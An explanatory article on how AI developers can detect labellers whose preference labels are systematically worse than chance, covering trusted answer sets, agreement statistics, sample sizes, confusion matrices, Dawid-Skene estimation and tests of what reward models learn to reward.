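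For specialist work, developers pay professionals to write down what counts as a good answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows workers at the data company Mercor. On one project, they spent hours on each task writing questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, which other workers reviewed. 凤凰网 traces the approach to worries that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Reviewers can dispute specific criteria when they are written down, but a criterion that the expert forgets will be missing from every judgement based on the list. One worker never learned whose model she was training or what it was for, which would make it hard to guess what the client wanted in cases the instructions didn't cover.

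A developer also needs a set of trusted labels to check labellers against. OpenAI's experience suggests some precautions. Two or more people from the developer's side should label each item separately and then discuss their differences, since discussion changed many of the researchers' verdicts in 2020. They should record their reasons, so that someone can later tell a considered judgement from an oversight. The set should include recent outputs of the model in training, and plenty of cases where a shortcut and good judgement lead to different answers, such as a summary that copies sentences from the source but misses the point, paired with a reworded one that captures it. Items still in dispute after discussion should be marked as disputed, because if the researchers forced an answer, labellers could be marked wrong for disagreeing with one researcher's opinion.

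### Contractors who let AI do the work

A labeller can now hand the task to a chatbot. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) found that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, says its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

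Labellers' use of a chatbot is a problem even if the chatbot is usually right. Fifty people who consult the same chatbot supply something close to one opinion, so a rise in agreement may be a warning sign.

It is hard to say how common this is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may be missing some. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use AI to produce text. These figures are for written work. AI use is probably harder to notice in comparisons, because someone who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on it leaves no prose to examine.

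Among researchers who noticed AI use, the signs mentioned most often were a recognisable writing style and suspiciously fast work. Neither proves that someone used AI, and software that claims to detect AI writing is unreliable. Under the guidance that Cox obtained for reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work, reviewers must judge the overall pattern and may not use such software. They also may not explain their suspicions, since that would help people hide what they are doing. This leaves an honest contractor under suspicion without useful feedback, whereas explaining disagreements was central to the 2020 project.

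A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices only weaken the signal in the labels, but each deliberately wrong choice cancels out a colleague's correct label.

### Four sources of divergence

Harvey and colleagues warn that labelling problems can look alike in the data but need different remedies. When labellers' answers differ from the trusted labels, the developer should consider at least four causes: unclear instructions, labellers taking shortcuts, lack of expertise and real disagreement about values.

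Unclear instructions can produce very consistent labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one labeller may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Someone who always reads it as "informative" will give the same answers when retested, so a consistency check won't reveal the problem, but definitions and worked examples can. Ziegler and colleagues suggested replacing some overall choices with narrower questions, such as asking what is wrong with a summary. Two people who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still agree that both faults are real.

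Shortcuts have more to do with working conditions. Labellers who know what the developer wants may still judge by length, copy, or rely on a chatbot's opinion because they are short of time. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among their working conditions. Longer instructions may worsen the time pressure because they take longer to follow. Hourly pay and realistic deadlines may help more.

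A labeller who lacks expertise can work slowly, follow every rule and still choose a persuasive wrong answer. These cases need a specialist or an easier question. Sometimes labellers lack information rather than expertise. In 2020, for example, labellers marked down news summaries for containing facts that weren't in the article. Some of those facts may have been true, but the labellers could check them only against the article.

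Labellers can disagree about values even when they have clear instructions, enough time and expertise. Two thoughtful people may differ on whether an answer about a political dispute is harmful, and there may be no single intended label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends recording and analysing such disagreement instead of treating it as noise. Stiennon and colleagues thought that researchers' labels were probably the wrong standard for contested questions, and that people from the groups a model affects should help define good behaviour.

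Some apparent disagreement about values arises because raters have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of research in which people answered survey questions even though they had none. In their own analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A majority can therefore depend on people whose answers are unstable, though the reversals don't establish which verdict was right.

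One way to separate the causes is to take a sample of disputed comparisons and change one condition at a time. If labellers agree once they have a clearer definition, the instructions were probably at fault. If they change their answers when given more time, they were probably taking shortcuts. If only specialists reach the trusted answer, the others lacked expertise. The causes can also occur together. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on labellers' disagreements, notes that people from different backgrounds may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

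Disagreements that remain after all these changes may be about values. The developer can then either write a policy into the instructions, which sets the intended label, or keep the range of answers. Without a policy, these comparisons have no agreed answer, so a labeller can't be worse than random on them, and the developer should leave them out when counting labellers' errors.

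## Testing labellers against trusted answers

A single wrong label is weak evidence about its cause. The labeller may have clicked the wrong button, the item may be difficult, or the labeller may have a habit of making that mistake. Only the habit keeps causing errors on the same kind of item, so a developer can detect it by looking for repeated errors.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two people check the same factual claims twice. Both people call a false claim about coffee curing depression "unverifiable" both times, which suggests that the item is difficult. One person rejects a true claim about vitamin D twice, which suggests a lack of medical knowledge. One person correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects the claim the second time, perhaps because of fatigue. The wrong labels look alike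 individually, so identifying their causes requires comparing labels across people, claims and occasions.

A small sample of items with trusted answers can be enough to detect a labeller who is worse than random. A labeller who guesses between two answers gets about n/2 of n items right, with a standard deviation of √n/2. A labeller who is right only a quarter of the time falls short of n/2 by n/4 on average, and this shortfall grows faster than the standard deviation as n increases. With 16 items the shortfall is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, while with 64 items they are 16 and 4.

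### Agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose a developer has trusted comparison labels for 400 pairs of summaries, and contractors have judged the same pairs. In 80 pairs, the worse summary copies sentences from its source. The other 320 pairs are ordinary.

| Comparisons | Number | Labels matching the trusted answer | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 320 | 272 | 85% | 0.70 |
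| Worse summary copies its source | 80 | 20 | 25% | −0.50 |
| All | 400 | 292 | 73% | 0.46 |

Raw agreement is the share of labels that match. The overall figure of 73% looks normal, since Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other at the same rate when they compared summaries in 2020. But on the copying slice, the contractors did worse than random guessing.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it guessing would produce. Cohen's kappa makes that adjustment:

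κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate at which the two sets of labels would match by chance, given how often each label appears in each set. If the better summary appears first half the time, and contractors choose the first summary half the time, expected agreement is 50%. Kappa on the copying slice is then (0.25 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.5.

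This calculation depends on recording each choice as "first" or "second", with the order randomised. If the developer recorded choices as "copied" or "reworded", the trusted label would be "reworded" for all 80 pairs. Contractors chose the reworded summary 25% of the time, so observed and expected agreement would both be 25%. Kappa would then be zero, and the same labels would look uninformative rather than worse than random.

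Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works with more than two labellers, missing labels and numerical ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two labellers and two possible labels, this becomes

α = 1 − (n − 1) · d / (n₀ · n₁)

where d is the number of items on which they differ, n is the total number of labels from both people, and n₀ and n₁ count how often each label appears. In Krippendorff's example, Meg and Owen agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095, because 14 of their 20 labels are the same and they would often match by accident. For the copying slice, treating the trusted set as one of the labellers, alpha is 1 − 159 × 60 / (80 × 80), or about −0.49.

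A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Krippendorff attributes agreement below chance to either systematic disagreement or sampling error, which are easier to tell apart in a larger sample. When the two labels are balanced, guessing produces an average kappa of zero with a standard error of about 1/√n, where n is the number of items. Eight matches out of 20 give a kappa of −0.2, which is less than one standard error below zero, and someone guessing would score that low or lower a quarter of the time. With 80 items the standard error is 0.11, so a kappa of −0.5 is about 4.5 standard errors below zero. Guessing would produce a result that low less than once in 100,000 samples.

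Two contractors can have a positive kappa on a slice where both do worse than chance. If each is right on a quarter of the copying pairs and they err independently, they will agree 62.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.25. Over all 400 comparisons they will agree 72% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's labellers did in 2020. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, treats a match with a trusted standard as stronger evidence than agreement between people, but notes that such standards are rare.

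A high overall score doesn't rule out a badly labelled subset. Many researchers accept labels once kappa reaches 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested that rule by simulating data with five possible labels, adding errors to the labels and training a small neural network on them. When the errors were random, they had little effect on the network, and its true accuracy was higher than its accuracy on the flawed test labels. When the simulated labeller overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its accuracy on the flawed test labels could be higher than its true accuracy. If the features predicted the labels only weakly, this happened even with kappa above 0.8.

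### Sample size and the number of slices

A developer who suspects below-chance labelling can use a one-sided test, since only accuracy under 50% would confirm the suspicion. The table gives the approximate number of trusted items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the problem. The middle column is for testing a single slice with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the last column is for testing 20 slices with the same total risk.

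| True accuracy on the slice | Items needed, one slice | Items needed in each of 20 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 620 | 1,330 |
| 40% | 150 | 330 |
| 35% | 67 | 145 |
| 30% | 37 | 80 |
| 25% | 23 | 50 |

Relatively few trusted answers are enough to detect a labeller's strong systematic error. Detecting labelling that is only slightly worse than chance takes hundreds, so a developer may reasonably decide not to look for it in small slices of the data.

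The last column is there because repeated testing produces false alarms. If contractors were guessing on 20 separate slices, a 5% test on each slice would, 64% of the time, wrongly report at least one as below chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of slices, so each of the 20 results must pass a 0.25% test. The result for the copying slice would pass the corrected test even with 1,000 slices.

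These figures assume that the judgements are independent, which is doubtful when a few people make them all. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest as a hypothesis to test that labellers who work under the same stressful conditions may shift their preferences together. Whatever the cause, correlated judgements contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose eight contractors judged ten copying pairs each, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2. A standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, leaving the equivalent of about 29 independent items. The result is then 2.7 standard errors below chance instead of 4.5, which is still good evidence for a slice tested alone but narrowly fails the 0.25% test.

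It therefore helps to count by person as well. If all eight contractors fall below 50%, they probably share the habit. If two contractors account for most of the errors, the problem is mainly with those two.

### Choosing the slices beforehand

Almost any set of labels contains some group of items where agreement is poor, so a developer who searches for such groups after seeing the results will find them. It is safer to write down each group in advance, along with the direction of the expected error.

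Shortcuts that save a labeller time are good candidates to test, such as preferring the answer that is longer, copied, more confident or listed first. Cases that the instructions handle badly and complaints about the model's answers are also sources of candidates. If the labels carry timestamps, the developer can compare the first and last hours of a shift as a rough test of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's idea. The developer can also use automated methods to find suspicious patterns, then test those patterns on fresh items.

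A random sample contains few examples of any rare kind of comparison. If copying matters in 2% of comparisons, a random sample of 400 will include about eight of them. To get more, a developer can search for answers that overlap heavily with their source and send extra comparisons of that kind to the experts. The developer can then give these comparisons less weight when estimating overall accuracy.

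### Confusion matrices

A poor score on a slice could mean that contractors have a bias or that the items are deceptive for some unrelated reason. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each trusted answer received each label, helps to separate these explanations. Suppose that in 80 of the 320 ordinary comparisons, the better summary is the one that copies. That gives 160 comparisons in which exactly one summary copies:

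| Trusted choice | Contractor chose the copy | Contractor chose the other summary |
|---|---|---|
| The copy | 76 | 4 |
| The other summary | 60 | 20 |

The contractors chose the copy 136 times, but according to the trusted labels it was the better choice only 80 times. They were right 95% of the time when copying was the better choice and 25% of the time when it wasn't. Difficulty alone would have pulled both figures towards 50%. The contractors chose the copy in 60 of the 64 disagreements, whereas unbiased errors would split about evenly. Counting disagreements in each direction, as McNemar's test does, can reveal a bias even if contractors beat chance both when copying is the better choice and when it isn't.

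A confusion matrix that sorts items only by their correct label can miss differences in how people mislabel items within the same category. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on the Amazon Mechanical Turk marketplace to relabel two standard collections of small photographs. In the collection with ten categories, the researchers divided each category into five groups of similar-looking images. People's mistakes differed between groups far more than chance would explain, so an image's correct label, such as "deer", only partly predicted the mistakes. In the other collection, which has 100 categories, the most common label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong.

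### Errors in the trusted labels

Trusted labels contain errors too. Some photographs in Wei and colleagues' data had the official label "flatfish", but workers who saw a man holding a flatfish chose "man". Such mismatches result more from the labelling scheme than from mistakes by the workers.

The effect depends on whether the trusted labels' errors are random. Let a be the contractors' accuracy, t the accuracy of the trusted labels and m the measured agreement between them. If the two sets of errors are independent and there are two possible labels, then

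2m − 1 = (2a − 1)(2t − 1)

If the trusted labels are right 95% of the time, a measured agreement of 25% implies a true accuracy of about 22%, and 85% implies about 89%. Random errors in the trusted labels move measured agreement closer to chance, but they can't move it past chance, provided the developer defined the slice without using those labels.

A systematic error in the trusted set can make accurate contractors look worse than random. If contractors were right 85% of the time but matched only 25% of the trusted labels on a slice, about 86% of those trusted labels would have to be wrong. That is unlikely for a set that several experts discussed, but possible if they applied a mistaken rule. OpenAI's researchers came to agree with their labellers about copied openings in news articles after reading the cases closely. If experts and contractors share a bias, no test against the trusted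 set will reveal it.

The practical check is to have an expert relabel a sample from the slice without seeing either existing label. The sample should include cases where the contractors and the trusted set agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the contractors' score by correcting trusted labels while leaving errors that both made uncorrected.

### The matched-noise comparison

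To find out whether the errors do more damage than noise, a developer has to train models.

The comparison needs two versions of the same training set, one with the contractors' labels and one with trusted labels. The developer reverses some of the trusted labels at random so that their error rate matches the contractors', which is 27% in the running example. The developer then trains the same model on each version, repeats the runs several times, and scores the results on separate trusted items. If the model trained on the contractors' labels scores worse by more than the variation between runs, the contractors' errors do more harm than random errors at the same rate. Comparing it with a third model, trained on the unaltered trusted labels, shows how much harm the contractors' errors do in total.

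With enough data, a model that can recognise copying would ideally score 100% if trained on the randomly corrupted labels and 80% if trained on the contractors' labels.

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) compared real labelling mistakes with artificial ones on about 500,000 product titles from the shopping site Allegro. Sellers had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, and the dataset also gave the correct categories. A standard text model scored 74.9% when trained on correct labels, 72.0% when 15% of labels were wrong at random, and 63.7% with the sellers' own mistakes. The real mistakes lowered the score nearly four times as much as the random ones. Artificial errors between the categories that a model most often confused gave a score of 70.8%, so most of the extra harm must have come from something else about the products or their labels. The gap may be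 somewhat exaggerated, because the two groups of products could have differed in more than their labels. The correctly listed products were popular ones, while the others were found through complaints and clean-ups.

Wei and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs. On the ten-category collection, standard training did four to nine points worse with human mistakes than with artificial mistakes with the same confusion rates between categories. On the 100-category collection, the difference was only about one point, and some training methods designed for noisy labels removed or reversed it.

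Other experiments found the opposite. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, replaced correctly labelled images with wrongly labelled ones from web searches, and these did less harm than random errors at the same rate. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) reports the same for sentences from how-to articles, as does *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) for images collected by keyword. In all three, many of the wrong examples were brought into the training set from outside, often from categories that the test didn't cover. Training a model to label an unrelated picture a "cat" may have little effect on how it classifies real cats. Contractors make errors on the kind of answers the model will go on to write, so the experiments with product titles and relabelled photographs are the closer comparison.

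OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) helps to explain why equal error rates can have such different effects. The researchers trained models on several sets of labels that had the same number of errors but differed in where the errors fell, such as at random, on the longest prompts or on the shortest prompts. Results varied widely. Models quickly learned to copy errors on the longest prompts, while random errors had no pattern to copy. In a more extreme test, the researchers added the weak labeller's verdict to every prompt. Models then recovered almost none of the performance gap between the weak labeller and a model trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% without the verdict.

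The comparison should use the model the developer plans to train, or one much like it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a class of simple learners that the harm from labelling errors depends on which errors the learner can represent. In one example, two sets of labellers have the same average error, 5, but the model trained on one set's labels has an error of 3 and the model trained on the other's has an error of 6. A developer can find out which case applies with a limited number of clean labels, but not with any amount of unlabelled data unless they make further assumptions.

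Accuracy alone can hide the harm done by wrong labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public preference dataset after reversing some of its labels. With 10% reversed at random, a small reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 points, but reversing about 16% halved the average difference between its scores for better and worse answers. With 30% reversed, errors on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while errors on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. In the pole-balancing experiment, by contrast, mistakes on near-identical images did little harm, so the type of error alone is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A developer should compare both score differences and accuracy on each slice, and also use each reward model to choose among many answers and have experts judge the ones it picks.

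Few developers have enough trusted labels to train a large model. Reidsma and Carletta suggest simulating the suspected errors instead. In the running example, the developer could take an existing reward model's choices as correct, reverse 75% of those in which the worse answer copies and 15% of the rest, and compare the result with that of reversing 27% of all choices at random. This costs much less than collecting enough trusted labels, but it will miss any pattern the developer didn't think to simulate.

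### A decision procedure and common false alarms

For a new batch of labels, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. List the slices to test, and the error expected in each, before looking at the labels.
2. Collect enough trusted comparisons for each slice, with the answers in random order. Set aside those on which the experts can't agree.
3. Calculate agreement by slice and by labeller, and apply the stricter threshold for multiple tests. If a result is suggestive but falls short, test it again on new items.
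4. Have an expert recheck a sample from any slice that fails. If the result holds, treat the labelling there as below chance.
5. Run the matched-noise comparison or a simulation, even if every slice passed. If the contractors' labels do more damage than random errors, the developer has a problem to correct whether or not any slice is below 50%. If they do no more damage, a below-chance slice may be a low priority, unless mistakes on it would be serious.

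Contractors' explanations of why they chose an answer can be unreliable. Wu asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers and explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had picked it. They did not notice the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and some praised the answer they had rejected.

The first thing to rule out is a software fault. A swapped column turns 85% agreement into 15%, even though the labellers did nothing wrong. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Changing the instructions can have a similar effect if the contractors followed the old version and the experts followed the new one.

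Rating scales cause another kind of false alarm. A contractor who rates every answer one point lower than the experts do will never match their ratings, but will rank the answers in the same order. In tests reported in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), systematic shifts in the ratings barely affected reward models, while large amounts of random error clearly damaged them.

The least obvious false alarm comes from using the trusted labels to define the slice. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons exactly one answer copies, and that the copy is better in 900 of them. If the trusted labels are wrong at random 15% of the time, they will mark the copy as worse in 85 of the 100 comparisons where it is worse and in 135 of the 900 where it is better. Contractors who are right 85% of the time on every kind of comparison will match only 42% of the trusted labels in this slice of 220, so they will seem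 to be doing worse than chance. A second, independent expert label on each item in the slice would reveal most of the 135 mistakes.

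## Finding shared errors when there are no trusted answers

Trusted labels are expensive, and for some tasks nobody can supply enough of them. But if several people have judged the same items, a developer can often estimate each person's accuracy from how often they agree with one another. The estimate goes wrong when people share a habit that leads them to make the same errors. To find such a habit, a developer has to guess what rule labellers might be following and look for signs of it.

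### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The standard method comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different answers about the same patient and often nobody learns the true one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the true answers.

Their model has two sets of unknowns. The prevalence πₖ is how often k is the true answer. Each labeller j also has an error matrix, in which the entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that labeller j gives label l when the true answer is k. The model assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, labellers err independently. The probability of the labels l₁, l₂ and so on that one item received is then

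Σₖ πₖ · θ₁(k, l₁) · θ₂(k, l₂) · …

Multiplying this over all items gives the probability of the whole dataset, and fitting the model means finding the values that maximise that probability. Dawid and Skene found these values using expectation–maximisation (EM).

1. Guess the true answers, for example by giving each possible answer a probability equal to its share of the votes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and work out how often each labeller gave each label for each true answer. This fills in the error matrices and the prevalences.
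3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal compare pairs of answers, and the fitted model estimates their accuracies at 80%, 70% and 30%. For one pair, Ana prefers the first answer, while Ben and Cal prefer the second. The probability of these votes is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 if the first answer is better, and 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.042 if the second is better. If both answers were equally likely to be better before the vote, the first now has an 80% chance of being better, even though it lost. Cal is wrong 70% of the time, so his vote for the second answer is evidence for the first and exactly cancels Ben's.

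Some versions of the model replace the error matrix with a single accuracy for each labeller. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that, with two possible labels, researchers call this the "one-coin" model and the full version the "two-coin" model. The full version matters if some labellers always click on the answer shown first. Two such people agree every time, and a single accuracy can make their agreement look like skill. Their error matrices show that they choose "first" 100% of the time, whichever answer is better, so their labels carry no information.

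EM often estimates an error rate as exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely believable, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. Their software instead starts from a weak assumption about each labeller, roughly equivalent to having already seen eight ratings for each true answer, 60% of them correct. This keeps the estimates away from the extremes. It also assumes that labellers do better than a coin flip, and the simplest case shows why the method needs some assumption of this kind.

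### Solving for three labellers

Code the two possible labels as +1 and −1, and multiply two people's labels on the same item. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they err independently, the average product is

(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, call 2p − 1 a labeller's reliability. This equals the factor 1 − 2η from earlier, where η is the labeller's error rate. Ana's reliability is 0.6, Ben's is 0.4 and Cal's is −0.4. The developer doesn't know these numbers, but can observe how often each pair agrees.

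| Pair | Agreement | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 62% | 0.24 |
| Ana and Cal | 38% | −0.24 |
| Ben and Cal | 42% | −0.16 |

Multiplying the two products that involve Ana, then dividing by the one that doesn't, leaves her reliability squared:

0.24 × (−0.24) / (−0.16) = 0.36

So Ana's reliability is either 0.6 or −0.6. The same calculation gives a squared reliability of 0.16 for both Ben and Cal, so each has a reliability of 0.4 or −0.4. The signs in the table show that Ana and Ben are either both better than chance or both worse, and that Cal is the opposite. The accuracies of Ana, Ben and Cal are therefore either 80%, 70% and 30%, or 20%, 30% and 70%.

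Both solutions give the same agreement rates, so the developer has to add an assumption to choose between them, as with the ambiguity that Luo and colleagues faced. If most labellers beat chance, the accuracies must be 80%, 70% and 30%. *StackingNet*, which applies the same algebra to AI classifiers, makes a similar assumption about the majority. Bonald and Combes assume instead that the average reliability is positive. The two assumptions lead to the same answer for Ana, Ben and Cal, but they can conflict. If one expert is right 95% of the time and two novices are right 40% of the time, the average reliability is positive even though most of the labellers are below chance. A developer who assumed that most labellers beat chance would conclude that the expert was right only 5% of the time.

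The method also needs at least three people whose labels carry some information. If everyone except Ana and Ben guesses, the developer learns only that Ana's and Ben's reliabilities multiply to 0.24, so they could be 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.8 and 0.3.

Estimates from agreement are less precise than a direct test. With 400 comparisons that all three people have judged, the estimate of Ana's accuracy has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. Checking her against 400 trusted answers would reduce that to 2 points, so the indirect method needs about seven and a half times as many items for the same precision. The gap widens for weaker labellers. Bonald and Combes prove that the number of items needed grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of reliability, so halving everyone's reliability means collecting about 16 times as many. The developer also needs more items when labellers overlap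 less, about 100 times as many if each person judges a random tenth of the items instead of all of them. The method can't use the many preference datasets that have only one label per comparison.

Even with plenty of data, it can be hard to tell which of the two mirror-image solutions is right. Bonald and Combes construct a case in which two strong labellers agree with each other and disagree with another two who are just as strong, while everyone else is barely better than guessing. The two pairs look equally reliable, and the only clue to which is right is that the weak labellers agree with it slightly more often. A team divided over whether detailed answers are thorough or padded could produce a similar pattern of labels.

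### Why a shared shortcut looks like skill

All of this depends on labellers making errors independently. In 80 of the 400 comparisons from the previous section, the worse summary copies its source. Two hurried labellers are right on 25% of these comparisons and 85% of the others, while a careful colleague is right on 85% of both. Suppose their errors are independent within each group.

All three labellers have a reliability of 0.7 on ordinary comparisons, but the hurried labellers have a reliability of −0.5 on copying comparisons. The average product for the two hurried labellers is 0.8 × 0.7² + 0.2 × (−0.5)² = 0.442. For a hurried labeller and the careful one, it is 0.8 × 0.7² + 0.2 × (−0.5) × 0.7 = 0.322. Solving for the three accuracies gives the following:

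| Labeller | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each hurried labeller | 73% | 83% |
| Careful labeller | 85% | 74% |

The method has ranked the labellers in the wrong order. The hurried labellers agree about copied summaries mostly because they make the same mistake, and the calculation treats that agreement as evidence of accuracy. The careful labeller disagrees with them and so gets a lower accuracy estimate. A developer who used these estimates to decide whose contract to renew would let the best labeller go.

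The full error matrix doesn't solve the problem, because it lets a labeller's error rate depend on the true answer but not on whether a summary copies. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a related failure, in which a dataset contains two types of item and the Dawid–Skene method can give most weight to people who are experts on only one type, then mislabel the other. Majority vote does better in that case, but it does badly when a few experts work among many people who guess, which is where the Dawid–Skene method works best.

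A developer who suspects copying could run the calculation on the copying comparisons alone. The true accuracies there are 25%, 25% and 85%, and the mirror-image solution is 75%, 75% and 15%. Both of the usual assumptions now lead the developer to the wrong solution, because most of the labellers are below chance on these comparisons, and so is their average reliability.

A few trusted answers can show which solution is correct. If the calculation shows that a hurried labeller is right either 25% or 75% of the time, the developer can check 11 of that person's labels against trusted answers and see whether most are right. This picks the correct solution about 97% of the time. The developer can therefore rely mostly on agreement among labellers to measure how far they are from chance, which takes many items, and use the trusted answers only to tell whether they are better or worse than chance.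 But the developer must already suspect copying to look at those comparisons separately.

### Labellers who answer wrongly on purpose

A lone saboteur does less damage to these methods than an error that many labellers share. Someone who deliberately picks the worse of two answers, as one contractor described doing, will have an accuracy well below 50%. If most colleagues are honest, the saboteur will disagree with them unusually often, and the fitted model will count the saboteur's votes in reverse, as it did with Cal's.

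When a task has more than two possible labels, a saboteur can choose which wrong label to give. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, assume that a clever saboteur will give the label they think is second most likely to be right, because others may find it plausible. But a saboteur who is mistaken about the right answer may give it by accident.

Dawson and Polikar also dealt with the lack of overlapping labels. They trained a separate model to imitate each labeller, had every model label the whole dataset, and combined the results. In one test on handwritten digits, nine honest labellers supplied 1,000 labels each and one saboteur supplied up to 49,000, about 84% of the total. Three leading methods that ignored who had supplied each label failed, while the new method stayed accurate because the saboteur was just one labeller in ten. When the number of saboteurs increased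 instead, the new method tolerated more of them than the others did, but eventually it failed too.

The labellers in these tests were neural networks trained on separate images, so the honest ones were unlikely to learn the same shortcut. If nine of ten real contractors favoured padding, nine of the ten imitation models would learn to favour it, and the combined labels would favour it too. The approach could also miss a contractor who labels most topics honestly and sabotages one.

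### Splitting disagreement into its sources

Chew and colleagues built a statistical model to measure the three sources of error in their fact-checking example, and tried it on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

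The model uses the item, the labeller and the round of labelling to predict the chance that a label is wrong. A typical label had about an 18% chance of being wrong. An item one standard deviation harder than average raised that to about 32%, a labeller one standard deviation more error-prone than average raised it to about 23%, and an unusually bad round raised it to about 22%. Items that the researchers classed as ambiguous had about nine times the odds of error, but the researchers based that classification partly on the labels, so some of the association is circular.

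"Wrong" here means different from the group's consensus, which seriously limits how well this method can find shared errors. If all four people made the same mistake, it would become the consensus, and the model would count it as correct. Chew and colleagues found almost no relation between errors and the number of words the two sentences shared. This result can't rule out that everyone used shared words as a shortcut, because the consensus would then have reflected the shortcut too.

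The researchers therefore tried a second definition, which counted a label as wrong if the person who gave it later rejected it. Differences between items nearly disappeared, and differences between people became much larger. People were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, even though those labels often differed from the consensus. They seem to have read the sentences in ways that made sense to them.

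The reviews also showed that some people approved of certain colleagues' labels more often than the strictness of the reviewer, the quality of the labeller or the difficulty of the item would explain. They may have shared a legitimate interpretation, but Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they could equally have shared a shortcut, such as relying on common words, or learned from the same examples. The estimates are rough because there were only four people. A developer could use these patterns to decide whose labels to examine together, but would have to read the labels to find out what those people have in common. The method needs several people to judge the same items, ideally more than once, and it would miss a habit that everyone shares.

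### Checking what a reward model has learned to reward

When labellers share a habit, it leaves traces in the reward model trained on their labels. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in a popular open reward model and in the 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic released for training models to be helpful and harmless.

They had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, mark each conversation for 19 features. Two were *target features*, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers wanted to reward. The other 17 were *spoiler features*, such as eloquence and a positive tone, which a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted the equation

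reward = baseline for the prompt + Σ β · (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not) + error

Revel and colleagues call the coefficient β the feature's imprint. It is the number of points the feature adds when the other features stay the same. They calculated imprints for the reward model before and after it was trained on these pairs. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as the developers would have hoped, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

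An imprint of 0.81 is large enough to matter, because an eloquent answer would beat an equally good plain one about 69% of the time if scores are turned into preferences by the formula that InstructGPT used. The people who labelled these pairs shouldn't be blamed for the bias, since the imprint was larger before the model was trained on their labels. A developer who measured only the finished reward model, without comparing it to the earlier version, could retrain contractors for a bias that came from somewhere else.

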